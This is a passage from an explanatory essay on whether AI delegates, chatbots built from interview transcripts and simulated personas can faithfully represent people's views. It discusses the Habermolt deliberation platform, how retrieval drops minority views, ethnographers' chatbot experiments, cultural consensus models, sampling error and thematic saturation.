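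Defenders can point out that human meetings are unequal too, and that a chair finds it hard to stop a confident speaker from dominating. Software can limit how much each agent says, rotate the speaking order and run all the agents on the same model. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns to use at any point, though they have not tested this. But a mother whose son confided in the assistant during a crisis may have more to say than other parents, and a strict word limit would restrict her as if she were seeking extra influence.

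### Habermolt

The participants in Anthis and colleagues' experiment had no chance to correct their agents. Low and colleagues built Habermolt, a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users, with correction as part of the design. When they described it in May 2026, it had 159 agents and had held 140 deliberations. It works in four steps:

1. The agent interviews its user and records what it considers important in a memory, a text document that the user can edit.
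2. On a schedule that the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations. It joins those on which it thinks it knows her well enough, and writes a short opinion on her behalf.
3. Agents may propose statements for the group to agree on, and every agent ranks all the proposals. A voting rule called the Schulze method then picks a winner by comparing the proposals in pairs.
4. The user can edit or withdraw what her agent wrote, and the platform recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her one recent action, chosen because a language model thinks it is especially likely to misrepresent her.

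A user can also send her agent to a particular deliberation. The agent then interviews her about the topic first. Otherwise, she may not know that the deliberation is taking place. In that case, she has given the agent general authority, as with a power of attorney, but has not instructed it on the question under discussion.

The topic interview seems to make agents' opinions more varied. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, using a score that rises towards 1 as texts become closer in meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those they wrote after a topic interview averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is". The agents may have defaulted to the model's prior because they had too little information about their users' views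 on the subject.

The evidence is limited. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, compared with 766 written from memory, and people who complete an interview on a topic may already hold more distinctive views. Different wording also doesn't prove that an opinion is faithful to the person. Still, opinions from agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models, were just as similar to one another (0.747), so the problem is probably not specific to one model.

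Having more general information about a user did not help. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more similar to the others. Low and colleagues caution that users with long profiles may themselves be more alike. But the result gives the company little reason to hope that a long interview about the nurse's work would prepare her agent to speak about teenagers.

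The interview can also influence the view it is supposed to record. In Low and Duys's example of a proposed social media ban for people under 15, a parent may lean towards the ban if the agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, and against it if the agent asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. The company could likewise get either answer to its own question by choosing what the agent asks, even if every parent had willingly appointed an agent.

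The agents also tended to agree on vague statements. Low and colleagues had two language models rate the winning statements from ten deliberations on a scale from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy, and the models' average ratings were 2.2 and 1.5. Agents could support them because the statements committed nobody to much. The company could not work out what its assistant should do from a similar statement about respecting both teenagers and their families.

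### How often people correct their agents

Of the 91 users whose agents ran on Habermolt's own servers and had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. This is a serious problem for the case for delegates, which relies on correction to distinguish them from personas. Some of the other 83 may have read their agents' opinions and been content with them, while others may never have looked. The platform offers no way to tell these groups apart.

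In the few corrections that users explained, Low and colleagues found three common complaints: agents overstated how strongly people held their views, left out part of a view, or wrote in a style the user would never use. To correct an overstatement, one user changed "always" to "generally" and added an exception for national security. A user who could not understand the opinion submitted in their own name asked for something simpler.

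Some of the overstatement may come from the instructions. Low and colleagues wanted Habermolt's agents to express a person's actual position instead of a balanced summary, so the agents had to open with a clear claim, avoid words such as "however" and never present both sides. This is a sensible precaution against bland opinions, but it discourages qualifications, which a nurse would need to say that the assistant should usually suggest telling a parent, except when the teenager is afraid of one.

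Correction did not always work. In 12 exchanges, about half of them prompted by an email, users saved a new version in 9 and gave up in 3. One user objected to an argument for world government by pointing out that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent rewrote the draft to concede the point but kept the conclusion, and the user left.

Even a successful correction usually updates the agent's memory, which affects what it writes in future, but leaves similar opinions in earlier deliberations unchanged. The user has to find and change those individually, so she has more to correct if the agent has been more active.

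Low and Duys think people don't check their agents because the deliberations have no consequences. They also think getting users to return is at least as hard as representing them accurately. They argue that if people never return, the agent stops representing its user and instead reflects the company that built its model. An AI company consulting agents that run on its own model would then be largely consulting itself.

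If that explanation is right, people might be more attentive than they are on an experimental website, because the company's rule would have real effects. But they would need to believe that a correction could still change the rule, and the company would have to leave enough time for corrections to do so.

### Speaking for people or helping them speak

Some researchers think AI should not speak for people at all. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends systems that help citizens express and understand one another's views "rather than speaking on their behalf". It takes seriously the need for communities to verify that messages represent their members. It also criticises liquid democracy, in which people can pass their vote to a proxy, because people struggle to judge how good a proxy will be and a few people can accumulate influence. The Project Deal results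 suggest that people would struggle to judge AI proxies too, and a few model developers could acquire influence over millions of these proxies.

Defenders of delegates can reply that help with speaking is only useful to people who have time to speak. Without agents, the decision is still made by whoever turns up. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes a theoretical study of participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Artificial delegates that had learned participants' voting behaviour stood in for absent voters, and the results matched those under full turnout. The same review reports less favourable results from an experiment in which people had agents make decisions involving risk for them. Some people gained much more than others, and most said they would rather make the decisions themselves.

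A delegate's value depends largely on how much of the person's time it saves. In Anthis and colleagues' process, the agent began by asking the participant how to divide the budget, the same question the group then discussed. If an agent asked the nurse about teenagers and their parents, her answer would give the company what it could have learned by writing to her. The agent would add to this by arguing for her view when others objected or the company changed its proposal.

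Habermolt's scheduled agents save users far more time, but they do so by writing opinions on questions their users may never have discussed. An agent that does this is predicting its user's view, much as a persona would, and relying on a general permission that most users never follow up. Requiring the nurse to approve each statement before it counts would deal with this, because any statement she didn't answer would be left out. But the agent would then save her less time, and people too busy to reply would again go unrepresented.

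## What happens to testimony when a chatbot answers from transcripts

The nurse can correct an agent she has briefed, but she can't correct a chatbot that answers in her name from last spring's interview. How well the chatbot represents her therefore depends on how a program turns the transcript into replies.

### From a transcript to an answer

The company's interviewers never raised the rule on teenagers, but some of the 200 people may have touched on the subject while discussing something else. Suppose an interviewer asked the nurse what the assistant should never do, and after several seconds of silence she said, "Pretend to be somebody's friend. I tell the girls on my ward to talk to their mum. Well, most of them. There's a couple I wouldn't."

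Transcribers often leave out pauses, so the silence may disappear before retrieval starts. The builder then cuts the transcript into passages. *Data-Grounded Empathy* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used passages of 200 to 300 Chinese characters, roughly a short paragraph. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) used passages of 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), each overlapping the next by 15%. Short passages can separate an answer from the question that prompted it, or a claim from its correction. If the cut falls after "mum", one passage contains the nurse's advice and the next contains her doubts about it. Longer passages make this less likely, but each covers several subjects, so a search may fail to match it to a question about one of them.

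An embedding model next turns each passage into a list of numbers, called a vector. Lin and colleagues' vectors had 768 numbers. None of these numbers records who spoke or when, so the builder has to store that information separately and make the program use it.

To answer a question, the program compares the question's vector, q, with each passage's vector, p. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

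similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for the length of the vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. A high score means that a passage deals with similar matters in similar terms. It isn't evidence that the speaker meant the remark seriously or that anyone else agrees with it. Agrawal and colleagues point out that people who disagree about a subject often use the same vocabulary, so their passages can have a high similarity score.

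The program passes only the highest-scoring passages to the language model. Lin and colleagues used 20 for each question, while Søltoft and colleagues used only the closest one. The model then rewrites what it receives. The nurse's chatbot might write, "I always encourage young people to talk to their parents." She did say something like that, but the answer leaves out the girls she would not send to their mothers and turns a remark about her ward into a general rule.

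If the passages come from several people, the model also has to combine them into one speaker. Lin and colleagues' chatbot speaks as Xiaomei, a 22-year-old server in a hot pot restaurant. It draws on three interviews with service workers, social media posts, and transcripts of documentaries and vlogs. Its instructions were to combine the passages it received instead of repeating them. Twenty-two people read one transcript of an interview with a real worker and one with Xiaomei, and they identified the source correctly half the time, no better than guessing. They rated Xiaomei's answers as more coherent than the real worker's, at 4.74 out of 5 compared with 4.18.

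One pair of transcripts is weak evidence, but it suggests that readers may not notice when a chatbot merges several people. They may even trust the result more, because a chatbot can smooth out contradictions that a real worker would leave in. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot tends to represent an "averaged or composite user" and may hide contradictory experiences.

### Four passages in forty

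Suppose the company's transcripts contain 40 passages about whether teenagers should confide in their parents. In 36 of them the speaker is in favour, and in the other 4 the speaker thinks it could put some teenagers in danger. If the program drew five passages at random, the chance of missing the minority view altogether would be

(36/40) × (35/39) × (34/38) × (33/37) × (32/36) ≈ 0.57

The first fraction is the chance that the first passage comes from the majority. The second is the chance that the next one does too, given that 35 of the remaining 39 are majority passages, and so on.

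| Passages drawn at random | Chance that none expresses the minority view |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 10 | 30% |
| 20 | 5% |

A program that draws five passages can't represent a 10% minority accurately even when it finds a minority passage, because one passage in five is 20% of what the model reads, twice the minority's real share. Random draws would balance out if the staff asked many times, but real retrieval normally returns the same passages for the same question, so asking again won't recover a view it missed.

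Real retrieval can also do worse than chance because it ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question. If the staff ask, "Should the assistant encourage a teenager to tell a parent?", a remark such as "I'd want my teenager to tell me" will score highly. Another interviewee may have said, "My stepdad read everything, so I kept quiet until I moved out." That could be the most important objection in the archive, but it may rank thirtieth because it contains neither "teenager" nor "parent". If the staff instead ask when it is unsafe to tell a parent, the four minority passages may fill four of the five places, and the chatbot could present a rare view as the usual one.

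In *WARP*, Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of distortion in hotel reviews, car reviews and a forum for online sellers. They labelled each document on a seven-step scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive), then calculated how far the retrieved opinions would have to move, on average, to match the spread of all the opinions about the same subject. For hotels, ordinary retrieval of 20 reviews was off by 13.6 points, more than a full step on the scale.

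Much of that error arose because only 40% of the retrieved reviews were about the right hotel. Excluding the others reduced the error by 46%, to about 7.4 points. Choosing reviews to match the known spread of opinion reduced it to 2.8 points, so ordinary retrieval misrepresented opinion even when it found the right hotel. But the experiment does not show that random selection is better. A panel of five language models compared answers written from five random documents with answers from ordinary retrieval. It chose the random ones in 16 cases and the ordinary ones in 36, with 104 ties.

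The remedy requires somebody to measure the spread of opinion before a program can match it. Thakur and colleagues had a language model label every document in advance. If the company did the same for its 40 passages, the staff could read the result, 36 to 4, and would hardly need a chatbot. They would also have to check how many people the passages came from, because one talkative father might account for six of them, and most of the 200 interviewees may have said nothing on the subject.

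Agrawal and colleagues, largely the same team at Amazon, tried a simpler method. They labelled each document for opinion and intensity before the search, which brought the retrieved opinions 18% to 48% closer to the real spread. They also reviewed 36 test collections that developers use to evaluate retrieval systems and found only one that dealt with summarising opinions. A company could therefore buy a retrieval system with excellent scores without knowing whether it drops minority views.

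### Three Danish archives

Søltoft and colleagues tried retrieval on material from their own research. They had gathered more than they could easily reread, and they hoped for a conversational partner that would react much as their interviewees had. They began in 2023 and tested the idea at a two-day workshop with other ethnographers and specialists in language models. Data-protection law ruled out sending the interviews to OpenAI, so they ran small open models themselves, ending with Mistral 7B. Newer models would probably avoid some of the blunders that led them to write four rules:

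1. The chatbot is taking part in a research interview. At first it replied like a job applicant, with pleasantries and self-promotion, and at one point it switched to the interviewer's role.
2. It should keep the conversation going. Early versions kept bringing it to a close.
3. It has not met the interviewer before. When they asked how it was today, it answered with details of its mental health and a stay in a treatment facility.
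4. It should not assume what the interviewer thinks. It had been introducing retrieved remarks with phrases such as "as you've mentioned".

The fourth problem came directly from retrieval. The model received text that didn't clearly indicate who had said it, and attributed it to the wrong person. A newer model is unlikely to mistake the interviewer for the interviewee, but it could still mistake one interviewee for another.

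Søltoft and colleagues found it odd to dictate how an informant should behave. Their interviewees had worked out what kind of conversation they were in. Briggs thought a researcher must understand this before interpreting any answer. Under the final instructions, the model also had to act as the "sole informant" and answer "passionately and opinionatedly". One of the archives contained about 3,000 interviews, so the model had to give one strong opinion from a collection that must have included many.

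That archive came from a project on European film audiences, in which people filmed themselves answering questions about planned films. More than 20 consultants had collected the interviews, and none of them knew the whole collection. When the group asked the chatbot for an original idea for a film about love, it proposed a story about a pill that makes people fall in love. They suspected the model had invented it, until somebody recognised it as a real project and described the plot. Even people who worked with the archive could not tell from the answer alone whether it came from an interview.

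The second archive covered cybersecurity in 30 small and medium-sized Danish companies. One ethnographer had conducted 57 interviews there, and the first version of the chatbot used about ten. Her interviewees often struggled with the subject. One asked, "What is this 2-factor thing called again?" Others looked away, or asked her not to judge them, as they typed passwords like 123456. Some said they had decided against authentication on a busy machine because it would cause chaos.

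The chatbot replaced the fumbling with complete answers and the correct term, two-factor authentication, because the model's prior filled the gaps with standard cybersecurity knowledge. Such an answer can be accurate and still hide the ethnographer's finding that people in these companies felt judged by experts and had practical reasons for breaking the rules. An official who relied on the chatbot might conclude that the owners understood the advice and needed only a reminder. The chatbot did keep some local detail, though. When the team asked what the head of a construction company did to protect data, it described everyday practices instead of listing expert tips.

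The third archive dated from the COVID-19 pandemic, when 16 ethnographers collected 230 interviews, 100 mobile diaries and more than 100 sets of fieldnotes in two months. Three years later, each ethnographer tended to return to their own material. The chatbot combined passages from different contributors, sometimes strangely. When asked how it was, it described getting through a difficult time with "happiness and joy tickling inside me". The ethnographers liked such answers because these led them to parts of the archive they had never read.

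Søltoft and colleagues admit that they kept testing whether the chatbots could reproduce their informants, but they came to think this was the wrong test because it treats the original interview as a pristine truth to copy. Ethnographers take interviews apart, compare them and look for surprises. On this view, a chatbot is useful if it starts discussions among colleagues, draws attention to ambiguity or turns up something unexpected, and even its wrong answers can do this. The polished cybersecurity answers, for example, annoyed the ethnographer, which helped her see how much the silences had mattered.

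This is a reasonable defence of the chatbot as a tool for ethnographers, though it still partly depends on the test it rejects. The answers annoyed her only because she remembered the interviews and could see that the chatbot had reproduced them badly. The company's staff were not present at their interviews, so they would have no memories to check a smooth answer about teenagers against, and would be more likely to believe it than to argue with it. Søltoft and colleagues also did not compare the chatbots with a simpler method, such as having researchers read random pages of each other's transcripts, which might have produced just as many surprises.

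### Nineteen researchers question a persona

In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) asked 19 qualitative researchers in the United States to judge a simulated interviewee. Sixteen worked at universities, and the group's subjects included gig work, disability and social media. Each researcher brought an interview transcript from a recent study, wrote a description of a similar participant and interviewed GPT-4 Turbo for 30 to 45 minutes as it played that participant. The model had only the description, not the transcript, so the study shows what a persona can do without grounding in interviews.

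Most of the researchers were sceptical beforehand, and the first answers surprised them. One who had studied care homes found that the persona made the same complaint as real residents, that they had little control over their daily routines. The amount of detail impressed others. One participant objected that detail is not the same as depth and said the model left its readers "drowning in detail".

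The researchers found more problems as the conversations continued. One, who studied how software manages workers, noticed that a single answer combined a worker's complaints with benefits that managers believe in but workers rarely see. Another had interviewed students admitted to elite universities. When she described a low-income Latina student, the answers focused on what the student's community lacked. When she left out the student's background, the answers described a well-supported student who had started preparing early.

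The personas also tended to accept too readily whatever a question implied. One researcher had assumed that ride-hailing apps gave drivers too little information about their work, but some real drivers had told her that they had all they needed. The model also revealed information too readily. A gig worker had been reluctant to discuss people who rent out their accounts, and the researcher could tell that he knew more than he would say. A model can produce an answer on such a subject without anyone having agreed to talk about it.

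Some of what people say depends on how long they have known the researcher. Occupational therapists in one study first said that they avoided separating people with dementia from other residents, which is the recommended practice. On the fourth day they admitted that they often had to separate them. The model repeated the recommended answer. A chatbot grounded in those interviews might do better, because the transcripts would include the admission, but only if its search found that passage instead of the first-day answer. Both passages are about the same subject, and the first-day answer is probably worded more like the question.

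Kapania and colleagues group the researchers' objections into six limitations. The answers lacked concrete detail from lived experience, and nobody could tell whose viewpoint they expressed. Researchers gained more influence over what they heard. Communities' perspectives could disappear, participants lost agency and the chance to consent, and the practice might make interviews seem unnecessary.

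They link these problems using the term "surrogate effect", from Neda Atanasoski and Kalindi Vora's book *Surrogate Humanity* (2019). Atanasoski and Vora argue that companies present robots and AI as replacements for human labour while hiding the people whose work keeps the machines running. Using a model in place of research participants displaces people who could have spoken, and hides both the people who wrote its training text and the often poorly paid workers who labelled its data.

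The effect may be stronger when a chatbot is built on real interviews. A persona based on a one-line description is obviously not the nurse. If the persona uses her transcript, the company can say, with some truth, that it has listened to her, and this gives it a reason not to contact her again.

In Carnegie Mellon University's article about the study, *Can Generative AI Replace Humans in Qualitative Research Studies?*, co-author Hoda Heidari says that models cannot supply what human participants contribute "no matter how good the technology is". The study cannot establish that from conversations with one 2024 model. The researchers also had professional reasons to defend interviewing, and some of the stereotypes they found might have disappeared if the model had been given their transcripts. The claim is more convincing for consent and disagreement than for concrete detail, since a better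 model could easily supply the detail but could not consent on anyone's behalf.

### Newer models still answer too well

More recent models still give overly complete answers. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal*, had 21 researchers practise their interview questions on simulated participants that ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The profiles came from published research, not interviews. One researcher said the answers "covered everything" she wanted to hear, so she felt little need for follow-up questions, whereas real people reveal things bit by bit. Nine of the 21 thought the simulations made interviewing too easy or lacked the difficulties of real interviews.

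The models also imitated communication difficulties crudely. When the instructions called for a hesitant participant, every answer began with "um". A researcher who works with deaf and hard-of-hearing people found the language too advanced, so she could not practise rephrasing misunderstood questions. Søltoft and colleagues saw similar faults in much smaller models, along with job interviews and abrupt endings that did not appear here.

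Knowing that an answer was synthetic changed how the researchers listened. One dismissed a surprising theme because it came from an AI, and realised they would otherwise have explored it. Another asked how anyone could tell whether the AI or the researcher is wrong when the two disagree. An interviewer can ask a person that question and learn something from the reply, but if the company's staff asked their chatbot to explain itself, they would only get more text from the same program.

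In *InterviewPlayground*, Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) show that developers can make simulated interviewees much less forthcoming. They wanted realistic simulated people to test AI interviewers on, so they gave each one 200 invented memories and a low, medium or high level of six traits, including memory, talkativeness and willingness to disclose. For each question, the program retrieves the five memories with the highest cosine similarity, after adding random noise to imitate forgetting. Three annotators experienced in qualitative research rated excerpts for realism on a four-point scale. Simulated people averaged 3.51 and real people 3.34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

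So a chatbot need not sound like an unusually helpful expert. But Ivey and colleagues imitated how people talk in interviews, not any individual. They assigned traits at random, within limits that matched the mix of traits in the group. A chatbot built this way could hesitate as often as nurses do and still hesitate where a particular nurse was certain. Simulated people who disliked a question also tended to tell the interviewer, while real people often kept quiet and mentioned it in a survey afterwards. The ratings did not pick up this difference.

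### What better engineering could fix

Several of these faults have fairly obvious remedies, although each one requires something from the company.

| Fault | Possible repair | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| An answer loses the question that prompted it | Store each answer with its question and the remarks around it | Longer passages and a more careful search |
| Several people become one speaker | Label every passage with a pseudonym and keep speakers apart in the answer | Interviewees' consent to being told apart |
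| A minority view goes missing | Search each person's interview separately and count people, not passages | Somebody to check how the program classifies their views |
| The model rewords a remark | Show exact quotations and check them against the transcript | Staff who read them |
| The model fills a gap | Decline to answer when no passage supports one | A test of how much support is enough |
| A pause disappears | Mark it in the transcript and link to the recording | A recording that the interviewee agreed to let staff hear |

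In *PersonaCite*, Truss (2026) built a system with some of these fixes, using customers' social media posts and other feedback instead of interviews. For each question, the system retrieves relevant posts, limits the persona's answer to what they support, and has it decline to answer when they aren't sufficient. A summary after the conversation links each claim to its source. Truss also proposes a card for every persona stating how many people and messages it draws on, which topics they cover, and where evidence is lacking.

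Fourteen professionals in design, product management and related fields tried the system and liked the citations and the admitted gaps, but still worried that answers might go slightly beyond the evidence. Truss did not test whether the answers were accurate, so it does not show whether the reassurance these features gave users was justified. A cited passage may also not fully support the claim attached to it. The nurse's chatbot could cite her words about talking to their mum in support of "I always encourage young people to talk to their parents", and a busy reader might take the citation as proof.

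Builders could avoid searching for passages by giving the model a person's whole transcript, as Park and colleagues did. The model would then have both the nurse's advice and her correction. It would still have to reword them, and it could only work with what she had said.

Better engineering can't recover answers to questions that no interviewer asked. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), a model predicts people's answers to 25 dilemmas from their interviews. The paper's subtitle, "Interviews Elicit Traits, Not Decision Policies", sums up the problem. The company might learn from a transcript that the nurse is cautious and fond of her patients, but that wouldn't tell it whether she thinks an assistant should give a frightened girl the same advice she gives on the ward.

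A transcript could record that a clinician paused for four seconds, but a chatbot built from it cannot recover what the pause meant. She might have been thinking of a patient, or deciding how much to tell a machine. The chatbot also cannot object or change its mind on her behalf.

If the company made all the repairs, its chatbot would be more honest and say much less. When asked about the proposed rule, it would show the nurse's four sentences with the question that prompted them, and add that no interviewer had asked her or anyone else about the rule. The staff would then have a good reason to write to her.

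## When a few informants can speak for a population

Even if the company made all those repairs and its chatbot never misquoted anyone, the chatbot would still contain the words of only 200 people, while the assistant may have millions of users. Many anthropologists have faced this problem when describing a whole community after long conversations with a handful of its members. In the 1980s, three American researchers worked out mathematically when that is justified.

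### An exam without an answer key

A teacher who has the answers can mark an exam and see which students know most. An ethnographer usually has neither the answers nor the marks. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to estimate both from the pattern of agreement between informants. Their cultural consensus model makes three assumptions:

1. Each question has one answer that is correct for everybody in the group.
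2. Informants answer independently of one another.
3. Each informant is equally likely to know the answer to any of the questions, which should all concern one topic.

An informant's competence, D, is the probability that she knows the answer to a question. If she doesn't know it, she guesses among L options and is right one time in L. Someone with a competence of 0.7 therefore gets 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 85% of yes-or-no questions right.

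Two informants give the same answer if both know it, if one knows it and the other guesses correctly, or if neither knows it and they happen to guess alike. Adding up these probabilities gives

P(agree) = D₁ × D₂ + (1 − D₁ × D₂)/L

Two people with a competence of 0.7 should agree on 0.49 + 0.51/2 = 74.5% of yes-or-no questions. A researcher can work backwards from how often two informants agree to find D₁ × D₂, the product of their competences. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three informants form three pairs, which is enough to estimate all three competences. The researcher then infers the answers, giving more weight to more competent informants. On yes-or-no questions, someone with a competence of 0.8 counts more than five times as much as someone with 0.2.

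Romney and colleagues tried this on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. Without using the real answers, they estimated each student's competence and recovered 39 of the 40 answers. Their estimates correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The one answer they missed was to a question about who starred in *Spartacus*, which most of the students got wrong. Four of the students were enough to recover 37 answers. By their calculations, nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 can settle 95% of true-or-false questions at a confidence level of 99%.

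### When the answers have no common source

Researchers can also test the model's main assumption, that everybody draws on the same set of answers. If it holds, differences in competence should explain nearly all the agreement between informants. Researchers check this with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying scales that could account for a table of correlations. They expect one dominant scale on which everybody scores positively. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* gives a common rule of thumb that the group probably has more than one "correct" set of answers if the first scale is less than three times as large as the second. A negative score means that a person tends to disagree with the others, and *Physician professionalism*, a study of how generations of doctors define professionalism, treats such scores as a sign of subgroups.

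Romney and colleagues applied the test to interviews from a Guatemalan town, where informants had sorted 27 diseases. When 24 people sorted them as contagious or not, the first scale accounted for 69% of the variation and the second for 8%. Everyone agreed, for instance, that measles was contagious and arthritis was not. When 23 people sorted the same diseases by whether they needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two scales accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores. Even the other 12 did not share a set of answers.

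Many writers had assumed that people in Latin America shared beliefs about hot and cold medicine. An ethnographer could have written a persuasive account of these beliefs from interviews with one articulate informant, and a chatbot built from those interviews could have repeated it accurately, but neither would have shown that the informant's neighbours classified the diseases differently.

Opinions about AI seem to be divided too. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied an extended version of the model to a 2021 survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI's risks, uses and regulation. They found four sets of shared beliefs, held by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most favourable, the groups rated the use of AI to automate manufacturing jobs at 0.18, 0.75, 0.02 and 0.94.

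Two of the groups gave answers near one end of the scale on many questions, so part of the division may reflect how people use rating scales. The survey also predates ChatGPT. But it gives little support for assuming the public has a single set of answers about AI. Age, gender and location barely predicted which group a person belonged to.

The company cannot run this test with only its question about teenagers. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that consensus models need a set of questions on the same topic. The staff would have to ask the same people perhaps twenty related questions.

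### Five nurses and five members of the public

Suppose the staff want to know whether a hospital requires nurses to report a child's disclosure of abuse. The hospital has one rule, and most of its nurses know it. If five nurses each have a competence of 0.7, and so an 85% chance of answering correctly, the probability that at least three are right is

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.85⁴ × 0.15 + 10 × 0.85³ × 0.15² ≈ 0.97

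Now suppose that 60% of the public would want the assistant to urge the teenager to tell a parent, and 40% would not. The staff ask five people chosen at random. The probability that at least three belong to the majority is

0.6⁵ + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² ≈ 0.68

Nearly one time in three, the five people would lead the company to mistake the minority view for the majority view. The company would need about 90 randomly chosen people to identify the majority view as reliably as the five nurses identified the hospital's rule.

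Even then, it would have learned only which side is larger. It makes sense to give less weight to a nurse who gets the hospital's rule wrong, but the 40% have not made a mistake. If the company used the consensus model on questions like this, it would give people less weight for disagreeing with the others. Romney and colleagues ruled out this use, writing that the model assumes a shared belief system, "not idiosyncratic preferences", and that preferences need other kinds of models.

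A few informants can be enough for some questions about values. If 95% of people hold a view, most of a random sample of five will hold it more than 99% of the time. Whether a few are enough depends on how far people agree, and staff with only a few interviews cannot be sure of that in advance.

They also can't find out by checking whether their personas agree. Agreement between informants is evidence of shared knowledge only if they answer independently, and 200 personas running on the same model all fall back on the same prior. Different models may share tendencies too. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) fitted the consensus model to real answers from ten countries in the World Values Survey. They fitted it separately to answers from ten older language models, which they prompted in six ways to answer for each country.

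The models agreed with one another more than people did on both corruption and economic values, but their shared answers matched people's on at least 80% of the corruption questions and only about 30% of the economic ones. On happiness and well-being, the models agreed with one another less than people did. A researcher who took the models' agreement on economic values as a sign of competence would have trusted the wrong answers. Pothugunta and Lalor say their results are not meant to replace asking people about their beliefs.

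### Thirty interviews and ten thousand replies

Suppose the company had interviewed 30 randomly chosen users instead of 200, and that 40% of all its users oppose the rule about teenagers. The share of opponents among the 30 will differ from 40% by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points. About one time in ten, opponents would form a majority of the sample. With 200 randomly chosen people, the standard error would be 3.5 points.

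Querying a chatbot more often does not reduce this error. Suppose 15 of the 30 interviewees happen to oppose the rule, and the chatbot reproduces every person's view perfectly. If the staff send 10,000 queries, each to a randomly chosen persona, about half the replies will oppose the rule. Treating these replies as coming from 10,000 separate people would give a standard error of half a percentage point. The company would report an even split with great confidence, although only 40% of the population opposes the rule.

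Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, compare a language model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a player hidden inside. They imagine that the model contains a fixed number of real people, one of whom answers each query. Unlimited queries would reveal these people's average view very precisely, but would reveal no more about the population they came from than these people could. The method estimates how many real respondents a model is equivalent to by comparing its simulated answers with people's answers to similar questions.

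For most models the hidden people are only an analogy, but an interview-grounded chatbot has a known group of people behind it. The underlying model has also learned from the writing of far more than 30 people, which might correct for an unlucky sample or might equally move the result further from the truth. The staff could not tell which had happened without asking more users.

These calculations apply only to random samples, which ethnographers seldom use. They usually choose a purposive sample of people they expect to be informative, such as a healer who knows many remedies or families who disagree about a marriage. If the company recruited ten parents whose teenagers had been in crisis, it might learn more about the dangers of its rule than from a hundred random users. But it could not calculate a standard error for the share of those parents who oppose the rule, because it chose them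 for their unusual experience. A program that searches their transcripts without accounting for how common a view is can distort the proportions further.

The company also can't reliably fill this gap by asking informants what other people think or do. *The Problem of Informant Accuracy* (Bernard, Killworth and colleagues, 1984) describes a study in which researchers questioned community leaders in rural Mexico. The leaders correctly agreed on publicly known facts, such as when their community got electricity, but agreed very little on what percentage of people there customarily ate eggs. Similarly, a nurse may know her hospital's rules well but have little idea how many colleagues approve of them.

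### When interviews stop producing new themes

Qualitative researchers often defend a small sample by saying they reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little or nothing new. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss, who introduced it in 1967 for building theories from data. *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* describes a well-known analysis of 60 interviews in which researchers reached saturation by the twelfth. The interviewees were fairly alike and the subject was narrow.

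Saturation concerns the range of themes, and a single mention adds a theme to the list. If a share p of people would raise a theme, the chance of hearing it at least once in n independent interviews is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Open-ended interview questions and saturation* (Weller, Vickers and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a theme that one person in five would raise, which has a 95% chance of appearing within 14 interviews. The same formula gives the other figures in the table.

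| Share of people who would raise the theme | Chance of hearing it in 14 interviews | In 30 interviews | In 200 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Over 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 96% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 51% | 79% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 25% | 45% | 98% |

After 30 interviews, a researcher will almost certainly have recorded both a theme that 60% of people would raise and one that 20% would. A list of themes doesn't show which is more common. A danger that only 2% would mention is more likely than not to be missing from the list.

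Counting mentions gives a rough measure of a theme's prominence, which Weller and colleagues call salience, but not of its support. If 4 of the company's 200 interviewees mentioned frightening parents without being asked, many of the other 196 might still agree that the assistant should allow for such parents.

Researchers can also reach saturation early because their interviews are shallow. Weller and colleagues analysed 28 sets of interviews in which people listed everything they could think of on a topic, such as fruits or things that mothers do. They defined saturation as the point where another person would add less than one new item. Reaching it took a median of 75 people, with a range of 15 to 194. When they kept only each person's first three answers, the median fell to 16, but those answers covered far fewer items. These were simple lists, so the numbers may not carry over to interviews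 about values. Still, a company whose AI interviewer asks few follow-up questions could stop getting new answers long before it had learned everything important.

### Copying people's mistakes about themselves

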